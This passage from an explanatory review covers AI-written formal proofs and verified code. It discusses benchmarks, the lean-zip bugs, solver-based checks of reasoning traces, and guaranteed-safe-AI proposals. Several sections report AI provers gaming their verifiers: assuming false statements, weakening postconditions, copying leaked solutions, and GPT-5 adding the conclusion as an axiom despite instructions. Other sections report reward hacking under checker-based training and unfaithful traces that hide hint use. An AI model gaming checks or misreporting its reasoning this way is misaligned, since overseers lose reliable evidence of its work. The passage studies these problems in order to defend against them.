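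Larger projects are harder because the proofs depend on each other. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) built *Vero*, a benchmark of 43 Lean projects with 2,705 specifications in total. They translated 13 projects from verified software and 30 from Python libraries, with AI agents drafting the material and people reviewing it. Within 90 minutes per project, GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting proved 87.3% of the specifications but finished only 27 of the 43 projects. No system finished the hardest ten. The unfinished parts often needed an invariant shared by several functions, but the agents kept trying to prove each specification separately. *P³* (2026) introduces a similar benchmark with tasks from 108 open-source libraries.

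Agents do much better when somebody else has written the code and most of the surrounding proofs. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that recent agents, including one running Claude Opus 5, solved between 93 and 100 of 100 such tasks in Lean. *SeVerus* (2026) removed existing proof material from verified Rust projects to test how much agents depend on it. All three models succeeded less often and cost more as the researchers removed more material. High scores on finished projects therefore overstate how well an agent would do on a new one.

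### Catching shortcuts

An AI system can satisfy a verifier without doing the intended work. The simplest ways are to assume something false, leave a gap in the proof or change the postcondition to "true". Bursuc and colleagues blocked these by scanning each answer for forbidden commands and preventing the models from editing the specification. Breen and colleagues ran similar checks, then had a language model look for subtler tricks, such as redefining a condition so that it is always true.

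Leaked solutions are harder to rule out. If a specification defines the correct answer by giving an algorithm, a model can copy the algorithm into the program, and the proof becomes trivial. Dafny and Verus let specification authors mark such definitions as "ghost" code, which the running program can't call, but a model can still rewrite the definition as ordinary code. WybeCoder uses a language model to check that each answer is an imperative program, one that works by changing variables step by step, because a copied mathematical definition usually isn't.

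Another loophole in Lean is that a programmer can tell the compiler to run different code from the code in the proof. The Vero grader checks for this, rejects unapproved axioms, and copies only the permitted parts of each answer into a clean version of the project. When GPT-5.5 wrote both code and proofs, the grader rejected its answers as cheating for 14% of the specifications it failed to complete.

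The choice of allowed axioms can also change a score. In the FORALL-LEAN-AGENT tests, one configuration of Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 tasks under the benchmark's own rules, but 89 under a stricter rule that excluded proofs with disallowed axioms.

### How often specifications were wrong

A valid proof can still verify the wrong property. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen successes for each language and source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations, so roughly a quarter of the sampled proofs, though valid, were about a different task from the one intended.

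Xie and colleagues searched for weak specifications more systematically. They took correct inputs and outputs, produced an average of more than 2,000 wrong outputs per problem, and checked whether the specification rejected them. This exposed 60 incomplete postconditions that human reviewers had missed. In one problem, the task was to find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, with −1 meaning that the number is absent. The specification didn't rule out positions below −1, so it accepted [−9, −8]. Their tool could run about 85% of the postconditions, and people reviewed the rest.

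Testing a specification with wrong outputs can't show that it is too strict for any program to meet. Ye and colleagues therefore let agents submit a Lean proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy or that several specifications contradict each other. While the researchers were building the benchmark, these proofs revealed several mistakes that human review had missed.

The most detailed evidence on faulty specifications comes from *Clever* (2025), a set of 161 Lean problems designed to avoid leaked and trivial specifications. Each problem has a human-written specification hidden from the AI. The AI has to write its own specification and prove it equivalent to the hidden one, then write a program and prove it correct. In the original tests, the best systems completed all these steps for only one problem.

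In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) repeated the tests with agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. They concluded that 80 of the 161 hidden specifications were faulty, and the Clever team accepted all 80 findings. In 48 cases the fault was a mistake in writing Lean. For example, 15 specifications used "and" where they needed "if … then". Suppose a specification should require that if a list is non-empty, the output is its largest entry. With "and", it requires every list to be non-empty, so no program can satisfy it for the empty list. Two other problems could not be solved without settling open conjectures, one of them about the Collatz sequence.

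Different methods found very different numbers of faulty problems in this benchmark:

| Method | Problems flagged |
|---|---|
| Random tests of the specification and program together | 10 |
| Property-based tests of the specification | 18 |
| Attempts to prove a program correct | 39 to 44, depending on the AI system |
| Comparison with a newly written specification | 80 |

Attempted proofs missed about half the faults because a weak specification is often easy to satisfy. Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the faulty specifications. Writing a second specification worked better because the agent then had to explain why the two were not equivalent. This method's advantage is somewhat smaller than the table shows, since the audit relied on the method to decide which specifications were faulty. The agents also had more computing time than a random tester needs.

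Comparing two specifications can also give a misleading result. To prove Clever's equivalence theorem, a model must show that the same programs meet both specifications on all inputs. If no program can meet either one, the theorem is true however different the specifications are. Two of Claude's equivalence proofs succeeded for this reason.

The audit also changes how we should read the scores. Under Clever's original rules, Claude completed up to 59 problems. It completed 151 of the 157 feasible problems when it only had to meet its own specification, provided that specification was a reasonable reading of the description. The second figure is less certain because the agent judged which readings were reasonable, although Sosso and colleagues inspected its arguments.

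### Correct programs that run too slowly

Breen and colleagues directly compared proofs and tests by translating their verified programs into Python and running them on the original contest tests, which limit time and memory.

| Result on the contest tests | Easy problems | Medium problems |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 32 | 6 |
| Ran out of time | 39 | 44 |
| Ran out of memory | 4 | 2 |
| Gave a wrong answer | 0 | 0 |

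None of the 127 programs gave a wrong answer, which is good evidence that the specifications captured the contest problems. It is not conclusive, because a program that runs out of time on a test gives no answer to check. The specifications set no limit on running time, so the AI could choose slow methods that were easy to verify. Part of the slowness came from the translation, since Dafny's sets and maps run slowly in Python.

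Ye and colleagues saw the same trade-off in five attempts at larger projects. The agents replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler one and proved all 250 specifications. When they had to use the original algorithm, they proved only 201. The simpler programs were correct, and someone who cares only about the output might prefer them. But a database or an operating system that ran too slowly would be useless even if it met its specification, so its users would need to specify speed or measure it separately.

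### The lean-zip bugs

Ten AI agents produced lean-zip, a Lean version of the zlib compression library, and proved it correct without human help. Its theorem that decompression recovers the original data applies to anything smaller than a gigabyte.

In April 2026 a programmer tested the library and wrote up the results in a blog post, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. They first deleted the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude then attacked the code with fuzzers, which run a program on many altered inputs to find crashes. Sixteen fuzzers completed 105.8 million runs in about 19 hours. Claude also wrote 48 files by hand, based on known attacks on zlib. The experiment found two bugs.

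One bug was in lean-zip's code for reading ZIP archives. A ZIP archive records the size of each compressed file, and lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without comparing the figure with the archive's real size. A 156-byte archive with a recorded file size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. An attacker could use such a file in a denial-of-service attack, shutting down a service that opens archives from strangers. The standard program `unzip` checks the size first.

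The other bug was in Lean's runtime. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. When n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, adding 24 wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved only about 23 bytes. The function that reads files would then write up to n bytes there. Writing past the end of reserved memory in this way is called a heap overflow, and attackers can sometimes use one to take control of a program. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to then.

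Neither bug contradicts the theorem about compression. The agents had proved nothing about the code that reads archives. The theorem is about `compress` and `decompressSingle` as mathematical functions on byte arrays, which can be any size in Lean's logic. The proof doesn't involve reserving memory, so an error in doing so can make the running program misbehave but can't make the theorem false. A runtime fault could also affect the kernel, as the overflowing reference counter later did, but the post does not claim that this one produced a false proof.

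Programmers who discussed the post online disagreed about what it showed. Some considered its title misleading because it suggested that a proof had failed. They compared the title to blaming a test suite for a bug in a file the suite never covered. Others replied that people run the whole program, including the runtime, and that someone whose computer has been attacked will not care which layer had the bug.

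According to the post, the original announcement presented lean-zip as verified "end to end". That overstated what the proofs covered, although the critics are right that the theorem stands. Anyone who opens archives from strangers relies on the archive reader and the runtime as well as the compression code. The archive bug is also a failure of specification, since nobody had required the program to reject an impossible size.

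The post treats the rest of the results as a success for verification, because the fuzzers found no memory errors in the Lean code itself. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Lean's design prevents most memory errors even in code without theorems, and Claude's assessment attributed much of the result to Lean's type system. Measuring what the proofs added would require testing a similar Lean library without proofs. The post mentions a better-known precedent from 2011, when researchers tested CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, and found bugs in its unverified parts but none in its verified optimization passes.

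### Testing AI-written code without a proof

Most AI-written code has no proof, and AI systems often write its tests too. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) measured how well such tests detect faults. Five models wrote many programs, and the researchers found faults by comparing these programs with reference versions. Tests written by language models detected at most about 30% of the faults, even when the researchers supplied fault-triggering inputs and a description of the correct behavior.

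A test pairs an input with an expected output. If the model gets the expected output wrong, the test can pass on a faulty program or fail on a correct one, so the paper recommends that people review the expected outputs. The 30% figure applies only to difficult faults, because the researchers had removed the trivial ones, so tests would presumably catch a larger share of all the mistakes models make.

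Property-based tests, such as those QuickCheck runs, check a general property, so they don't need a separate expected output for each input. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) compares such tests with ordinary ones, both written by Claude, on 16 problems whose standard solutions had failed on extra test cases. It suggests using the two together, but a sample of 16 problems chosen for their hidden errors doesn't show how often either method would help in ordinary work.

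The largest of these studies, *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026), used two AI systems to write tests for ten established programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the machine learning library PyTorch. The researchers filed 180 bug reports. Of these, 44 were duplicates of reports that other people had filed after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have learned of the bugs from those reports. Maintainers confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and fixed 23.

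These numbers don't give a false-alarm rate, because the 71 unconfirmed reports may include both mistakes and real bugs that the maintainers had not yet examined or did not consider worth fixing. Older fuzzers designed for a particular kind of program reached more of the code in the compilers and PostgreSQL than tests written by the stronger of the two AI systems did, but less of the code in PyTorch.

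### Why the success rates can't be compared directly

The proof benchmarks tend to exclude code that is hard to verify. Xie and colleagues left out problems that needed decimal arithmetic or complex data structures. They also discarded any problem that an AI agent had not verified after 20 minutes alone and another 20 with an expert's help. Ye and colleagues' projects include few programs that run several processes at once, which are among the hardest to get right.

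The testing studies have the opposite bias, toward faults that are hard to find. One removed easy faults, and another looked for bugs in mature programs that many people had already tested. So even if proofs often succeeded on selected problems and tests found few of the difficult faults, that doesn't show that proof is more effective than testing.

It is also hard to compare how much computing proving and fuzzing take. We know how long the fuzzers ran on lean-zip, but the blog post does not report how much computing the ten agents used to write and prove it. None of the testing studies above used bounded model checking, so we can't learn from them how many bugs it would find in AI-written code or how many false alarms it would raise. A fair trial would run provers, fuzzers and model checkers on the same AI-written programs with known bugs, and allow each the same amount of computing and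 human help.

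## What a certificate says about how the AI reasoned

Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way wherever it came from, so a certificate reveals very little about the proof's source. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that the theorem follows from Lean's axioms, but not why Claude tried one approach before another, whether Claude's own summary of the proof would be accurate, or whether its next proof will be valid.

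An explanation can differ from the proof even when both are correct. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to put a short argument about symmetric matrices, which are square tables of real numbers with a_ij = a_ji, into Lean. The theorem is that the sum of the diagonal entries of A² is never negative. The written argument first changes coordinates so that every entry of A off the diagonal is 0, which makes each diagonal entry of A² a square. The Lean proof skips this change and uses a_ij = a_ji to rewrite the sum as the sum of all the a_ij², which can't be negative. Someone who read only the written argument would have the wrong idea of what Lean had checked, as with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper.

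A certificate also covers only one answer. This matters little if a machine can check the next answer too, but people ask AI systems many questions that have no formal statement, such as whether a tax rule applies to them. For these questions, researchers have tried to check the reasoning a model writes before its answer, called its chain of thought or reasoning trace.

### Checking written reasoning step by step

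In some systems, a language model translates a question into logic and a solver works out the answer. *CPUNeSy* (2026) traces this approach to Logic-LM, LINC and SatLM, three systems from 2023. Newer tools use the solver to check reasoning that a model has already written.

Suppose a model writes, "All dogs are mammals. Some mammals are brown. So some dogs are brown." All three sentences are true, but the argument has the form "all A are B, some B are C, so some A are C". To test it, a tool gives a solver the two premises and the negation of the conclusion. The solver can return this countermodel with two elements:

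| Element | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |

The only A is also a B, and element 2 is both a B and a C, so the premises hold. No element is both an A and a C, so the conclusion fails. Replacing dogs, mammals and brown things with cats, animals and things that can fly gives an argument of the same form with a false conclusion.

An even smaller countermodel has one element, which is a B and a C but not an A. In logic, "all A are B" is true when there are no A's. Many people would say that "all dogs are mammals" implies that dogs exist, so a tool's verdict can depend on how it translates an ordinary word like "all". The two-element countermodel works under either reading.

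*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to longer arguments. A language model translates each step into first-order logic, and the SMT solver Z3 tests whether the earlier statements prove the step, contradict it or do neither. If they do neither, the language model suggests a missing premise from the question, a source document or common sense, and Z3 repeats the test.

In their example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent. The question is whether he qualifies in 2023 for a benefit for children under 21. The trace includes the step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023". This doesn't follow from his birth year alone, because the solver has no information about how ages work. The tool adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, and the step then follows.

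The paper wrongly claims that the tool would report a contradiction if the step had put Charlie's age at 15 or less. Ages of 10 and 17 both satisfy the added premise, so the premise neither proves nor rules out the altered step. An age of 17 is a counterexample to the inference, and the right label is "ungrounded", which the tool uses for steps it can't support. To get a contradiction, the tool would also need a lower limit on Charlie's age.

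Adding premises can also hide a bad step. In the argument about dogs, a language model could supply "some dogs are brown" as common sense, which would make the step valid by assuming its conclusion. Feng and colleagues used a language model to judge the added premises. On tax-law questions, it rated 84% of the common-sense premises acceptable and 77% necessary.

They tested the tool on traces written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The last column is calculated from their other figures:

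| Questions | Traces that passed | Correct answers, all traces | Correct answers, traces that passed | Correct answers, traces that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | 61% |
| Biomedical questions | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 80% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 79% |

A pass was a strong sign that the answer was right for the logic puzzles, but it made little difference for the biomedical questions. In both realistic sets, most traces failed even though most answers were correct. These figures measure only the final answers, so they don't show how often the tool accepted a bad step.

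Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, checked the individual steps in 10,830 reasoning traces from ten models. GPT-4o translated each trace for the theorem prover Vampire, which tried to prove or refute every step from the premises. They then tested whether the proved steps were enough to establish the conclusion. Some correct answers had no valid argument behind them. In one puzzle, GPT-3.5 had to decide whether "Fiona is not big" followed from the premises. Its answer and every step were correct, but it had proved that Anne was big, so the argument was about the wrong person. Models trained for reasoning gave complete arguments more often than general-purpose models, even on simple puzzles where both groups were about equally accurate.

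In a separate test, the researchers took 200 puzzle arguments and damaged most of them by adding false steps, removing necessary ones or both. The tool correctly identified the type of damage, or its absence, in 99% of cases. GPT-4o did so in 81% of cases when it judged the arguments directly, and DeepSeek-R1 in 90%. This is good evidence that a theorem prover judges formal arguments better than those models did. But the puzzles used simple, repetitive sentences that GPT-4o translated almost perfectly.

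*Safe* (2025) turns individual steps of mathematical reasoning into Lean theorems. If a model rewrites an inequality, the old inequality becomes the assumption and the new one becomes the statement to prove. *StepProof* (Hu and Grechuk, 2025) similarly divides a written proof into parts that a prover can verify sentence by sentence. Hu and Grechuk found that small manual changes to the written proofs improved the results. Such changes are reasonable when an author wants help checking a proof, but the machine then no longer checks exactly what the author wrote.

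### When the translation is wrong

Zheng and colleagues' tool failed on about 1% of the traces for each of two sets of artificial puzzles. On FOLIO, a set of problems that people wrote in more natural English, it failed on 32%, mostly because of translation errors. For example, GPT-4o translated "either a plant or an animal" so that something could be both. In another problem, it used two different names for "referee observer", so the prover couldn't connect the premises. *From Hypothesis to Premises* (2025) also reports that translation was accurate on artificial puzzles but much less accurate on FOLIO and on AR-LSAT, another set of problems in varied language.

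Small errors add up over an argument. On average, GPT-4o's translations of FOLIO premises were logically equivalent to the reference version 88% of the time. If errors were independent, it would translate every sentence of an eight-sentence argument correctly only 37% of the time. Some errors don't affect the conclusion. Zheng and colleagues' tool also retried a translation, up to three attempts, if Vampire's verdict differed from the known answer. Someone with a new question has no known answer to compare with, so the tool would probably be less reliable in ordinary use.

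*FOL-Proof* (2026) gives a much lower success rate. Of 3,000 translations by language models, 1,288 were malformed and only 692 matched the reference meaning. Some mistakes are easy to miss. "Some guard watches every door" can mean that one guard watches all the doors or that each door has a guard, possibly a different one. *FOL-Proof* describes translations of such sentences that used the second reading and passed validation, although the reference used the first. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) notes that studies disagree about how well language models translate into first-order logic, and it criticizes how researchers have measured this. A translation accuracy figure is therefore not very informative without the model, type of text and scoring method.

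*SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool meant to distinguish bad translations from bad reasoning. The tool translates both the original trace and a stricter restatement of it. If the two translations disagree, or if an apparent error disappears after a small rewording that still fits the text, the tool classifies the problem as a translation error. Otherwise, it looks for a countermodel to the step. On 240 human-audited traces, the tool had an F1 score of 70.7 out of 100, where a higher score means fewer misses and false alarms. It did better than the other methods tested but still made many errors.

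Comparing two translations works best when their errors are independent. Here one language model produces both, so it may mistranslate a sentence the same way twice, much as lean4lean shared a bug with the kernel it was based on. Repeated correction reduced the share of traces with syntax-level translation errors from 20% to almost zero, but a formula with correct syntax can still have the wrong meaning.

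An AI system can also get a valid proof by changing the problem. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems in English. The models had to write the premises as Lean axioms and then prove or refute the conclusion. When a model did both in one pass, the researchers found no systematic cheating, even when they hinted in the prompt that a literal translation might not be enough. The models usually reported that they couldn't find a proof.

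The results changed when the researchers fixed the translation before asking for a proof. GPT-5 added new axioms in 107 of 909 runs, despite instructions not to. The researchers classified 105 of these cases, and in 59 the new axiom was the conclusion itself. Lean's axiom audit can't distinguish the added axioms from legitimate premises here, because those premises are also axioms. Comparing the final code with the fixed translation does expose the additions, which is also why comparator needs a trusted statement file.

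DeepSeek-R1 almost never added axioms but sometimes mistranslated the premises. In one problem, the premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most at the last Summer Olympics. The proof requires a link between Tokyo and the last Summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it mentioned the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Comparing the two stages could not catch this, because the error was already in the fixed translation. The only warning was a remark in the model's reasoning trace that this reading "would make the theorem trivial".

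### Whether the trace explains the answer

In the medals problem, the trace showed something that the certificate could not. How far people can rely on such traces depends on whether they are faithful, meaning that they reflect what led to the answer. Cui and colleagues instead call a trace faithful if its answer is correct and it has no detectable error. In the first sense, faithfulness is separate from validity, since a model can write a valid trace but reach its answer another way, or make a mistake and record it accurately.

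To test faithfulness, researchers often add a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer, and look for cases where the hint changes the model's answer. They then check whether the trace mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models acknowledged using a hint less than 20% of the time.

When a hint leads a model to a correct answer and the model then writes a valid derivation of it, a solver will rightly accept the derivation, because the answer follows from the premises whatever role the hint played. The model might have followed a hint to a wrong answer just as readily, but its derivation would then have to contain a bad step or a false premise, since no valid derivation from true premises would exist. Solvers can therefore catch some unfaithful reasoning when it leads to a wrong answer, but there is no error for them to find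 when the answer is right and the derivation is valid.

Models also write unfaithful traces when they aren't given hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models answered "Yes" both to "Is X greater than Y?" and to "Is Y greater than X?" Checking each trace separately could miss the contradiction if the two traces used different premises, but a solver given both conclusions together would find it.

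Another approach is to change the reasoning and see what happens to the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors into the written steps and checks whether the rest of the model's output follows them. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the altered step, or it may have corrected the error without mentioning it. The paper concludes that how much the written steps matter depends on how hard the task is.

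*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) changes a model's internal activity instead, choosing each change so that the answer should switch to a particular new one if the stated step matters. This is more informative than a test that only makes the model less accurate, since damage to almost any part of a model can reduce accuracy. The paper also runs an ordinary text-based test on the same questions to measure how much the two methods disagree.

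*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) gives some evidence that traces are related to answers. It looked for internal features that a model uses both when reasoning in writing and when predicting the answer. During written reasoning, these shared features had on average 88% of the effect of all the features used to predict the answer. But they had a similar effect when the model answered directly, so the model may be able to use the same information without the written steps.

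How much an unfaithful trace matters depends on what the trace is used for. If a person accepts the premises and wants to know whether the conclusion follows, a correctly translated, valid derivation is enough. Someone who reads traces to find out what a model is trying to do needs a faithful one. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* suggests translating models' reasoning into logic to monitor them in real time. Even with perfect translation, this monitoring would be unreliable if a model could reach harmful decisions without writing down its reasons.

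### Training against a checker

Developers often train AI provers by rewarding any proof that a checker accepts. If the checker has a flaw, a proof that uses the flaw earns the same reward as a genuine one. Training then makes such proofs more common, especially on problems where genuine proofs are hard to find. The model doesn't have to understand the flaw or intend to cheat.

Kim and colleagues saw a pattern that fits this. On problems where GPT-5 added axioms in some runs but not others, the runs with added axioms took an average of 2.06 attempts, compared with 1.31 for the rest. This suggests that the model added axioms after failing to solve the problem without them. The experiment tested models that were already trained, so it shows a shortcut that training could reinforce, but not how often training does so. The Vero grader's rejection of some of GPT-5.5's verified code as cheating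 also shows that capable models find shortcuts, however they learned them.

Feng and colleagues did use a checker's verdicts for training. They first trained a small model on traces that had passed VeriCoT, then trained it further to prefer passing traces to failing ones. The second stage had these results:

| Questions | Traces that passed, before and after | Correct answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
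| Logic puzzles | 23.2% → 27.8% | 51.1% → 51.8% |
| Biomedical questions | 22.9% → 26.8% | 79.7% → 79.4% |

The model became better at satisfying the checker but hardly any better at answering the questions. A rising pass rate is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning once the pass rate is part of the training target. The model did not necessarily exploit errors in the checker, since it may have learned to write clearer or more complete arguments for the answers it would have given anyway.

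Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the formal statement out of the prover's control, auditing the axioms, and testing finished models with a checker not used in training. The problem is harder for traces, because training a model to write traces that pass can improve the text without changing how the model reaches its answers. So anyone who wants to use traces as evidence about that process has a reason not to train on them.

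### The argument for guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a way to use machine-checked proofs for AI safety, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. As Kim and colleagues summarize it, the proposal has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
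- a verifier, which produces a proof certificate that people can audit

A world model in this sense is a set of assumptions about the world. Logicians use "model" for each situation those assumptions allow, not for the assumptions themselves.

The argument is that a proof covers every situation the world model allows, not just the ones people test. A simple, trusted program can check the proof. People could therefore let a far more capable AI write both a plan and a proof that the plan is safe, and reject any plan without a valid proof. They would not need to know how the AI reasoned or whether its explanation was faithful.

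An AI might write a controller for a water tank whose level must never reach 100 cm. The world model assumes that the water rises by at most 2 cm a minute when the inlet is open and never rises when it is closed. Every five minutes, the controller opens the inlet if the level is below 90 cm and closes it otherwise. The level can rise by at most 10 cm between checks, so if it starts below 100 cm, it stays below 100 cm. A proof assistant could easily verify this no matter who wrote the controller.

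Now suppose a pressure surge makes the water rise by 3 cm a minute. If the level is 89 cm when the inlet opens, it reaches 104 cm before the next check. The proof is still valid, but it is about a tank that fills more slowly than the real one. Fetzer raised this kind of objection to program verification. It is more serious for an AI system that acts in the world than for a sorting program, because the proof depends on assumptions about much more than a computer. Even the assumptions about the computer can be false. In the Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly accesses some rows of a memory chip, which changes bits in neighboring rows that it never wrote to.

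Engineers can make the assumptions more cautious. If they assume a rise of up to 4 cm a minute and lower the threshold to 80 cm, the same proof works and covers the surge, but the tank holds less water. They can also prove a limit on the probability of failure instead of ruling failure out, or add a sensor that closes the inlet when the water rises faster than the model allows. The sensor helps only if it works and there is still time to act.

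These replies are convincing for systems with few ways to affect the world and well-understood physics, but much less so for an AI that advises millions of people or designs new organisms. Nobody has a mathematical description of how people respond to advice that is both accurate and strong enough to prove the advice harmless. A more cautious description might allow so many reactions that no useful advice could be proved harmless.

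Writing the safety specification is also difficult. A controller that never opens the inlet keeps the water below 100 cm but leaves the town without water. Engineers can require a minimum water level too, but "harm to people" has no formal definition that would cover everything a general-purpose AI might do.

Better AI provers don't remove these difficulties. In 2025 ARIA, a British research funding agency with a program based on similar ideas, dropped a plan to fund a new organization that would develop specialized AI for its verification tools. ARIA expected general progress in AI to achieve the same technical goals, and chose to expand the tools instead. If ARIA is right, finding proofs will become the easier part of the work, and people will spend more of their effort on world models and specifications.

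AI systems could help write those as well, but Kim and colleagues warn that this would bring back the translation problem. If an AI translates a safety requirement from English into logic and then proves that its plan meets the requirement, the verifier checks the proof but not the translation. In the medals problem, DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated one sentence about the Olympics and got a valid proof as a result. A world model could contain thousands of such sentences, and people would have to check them without an agreed formal version to compare them with.
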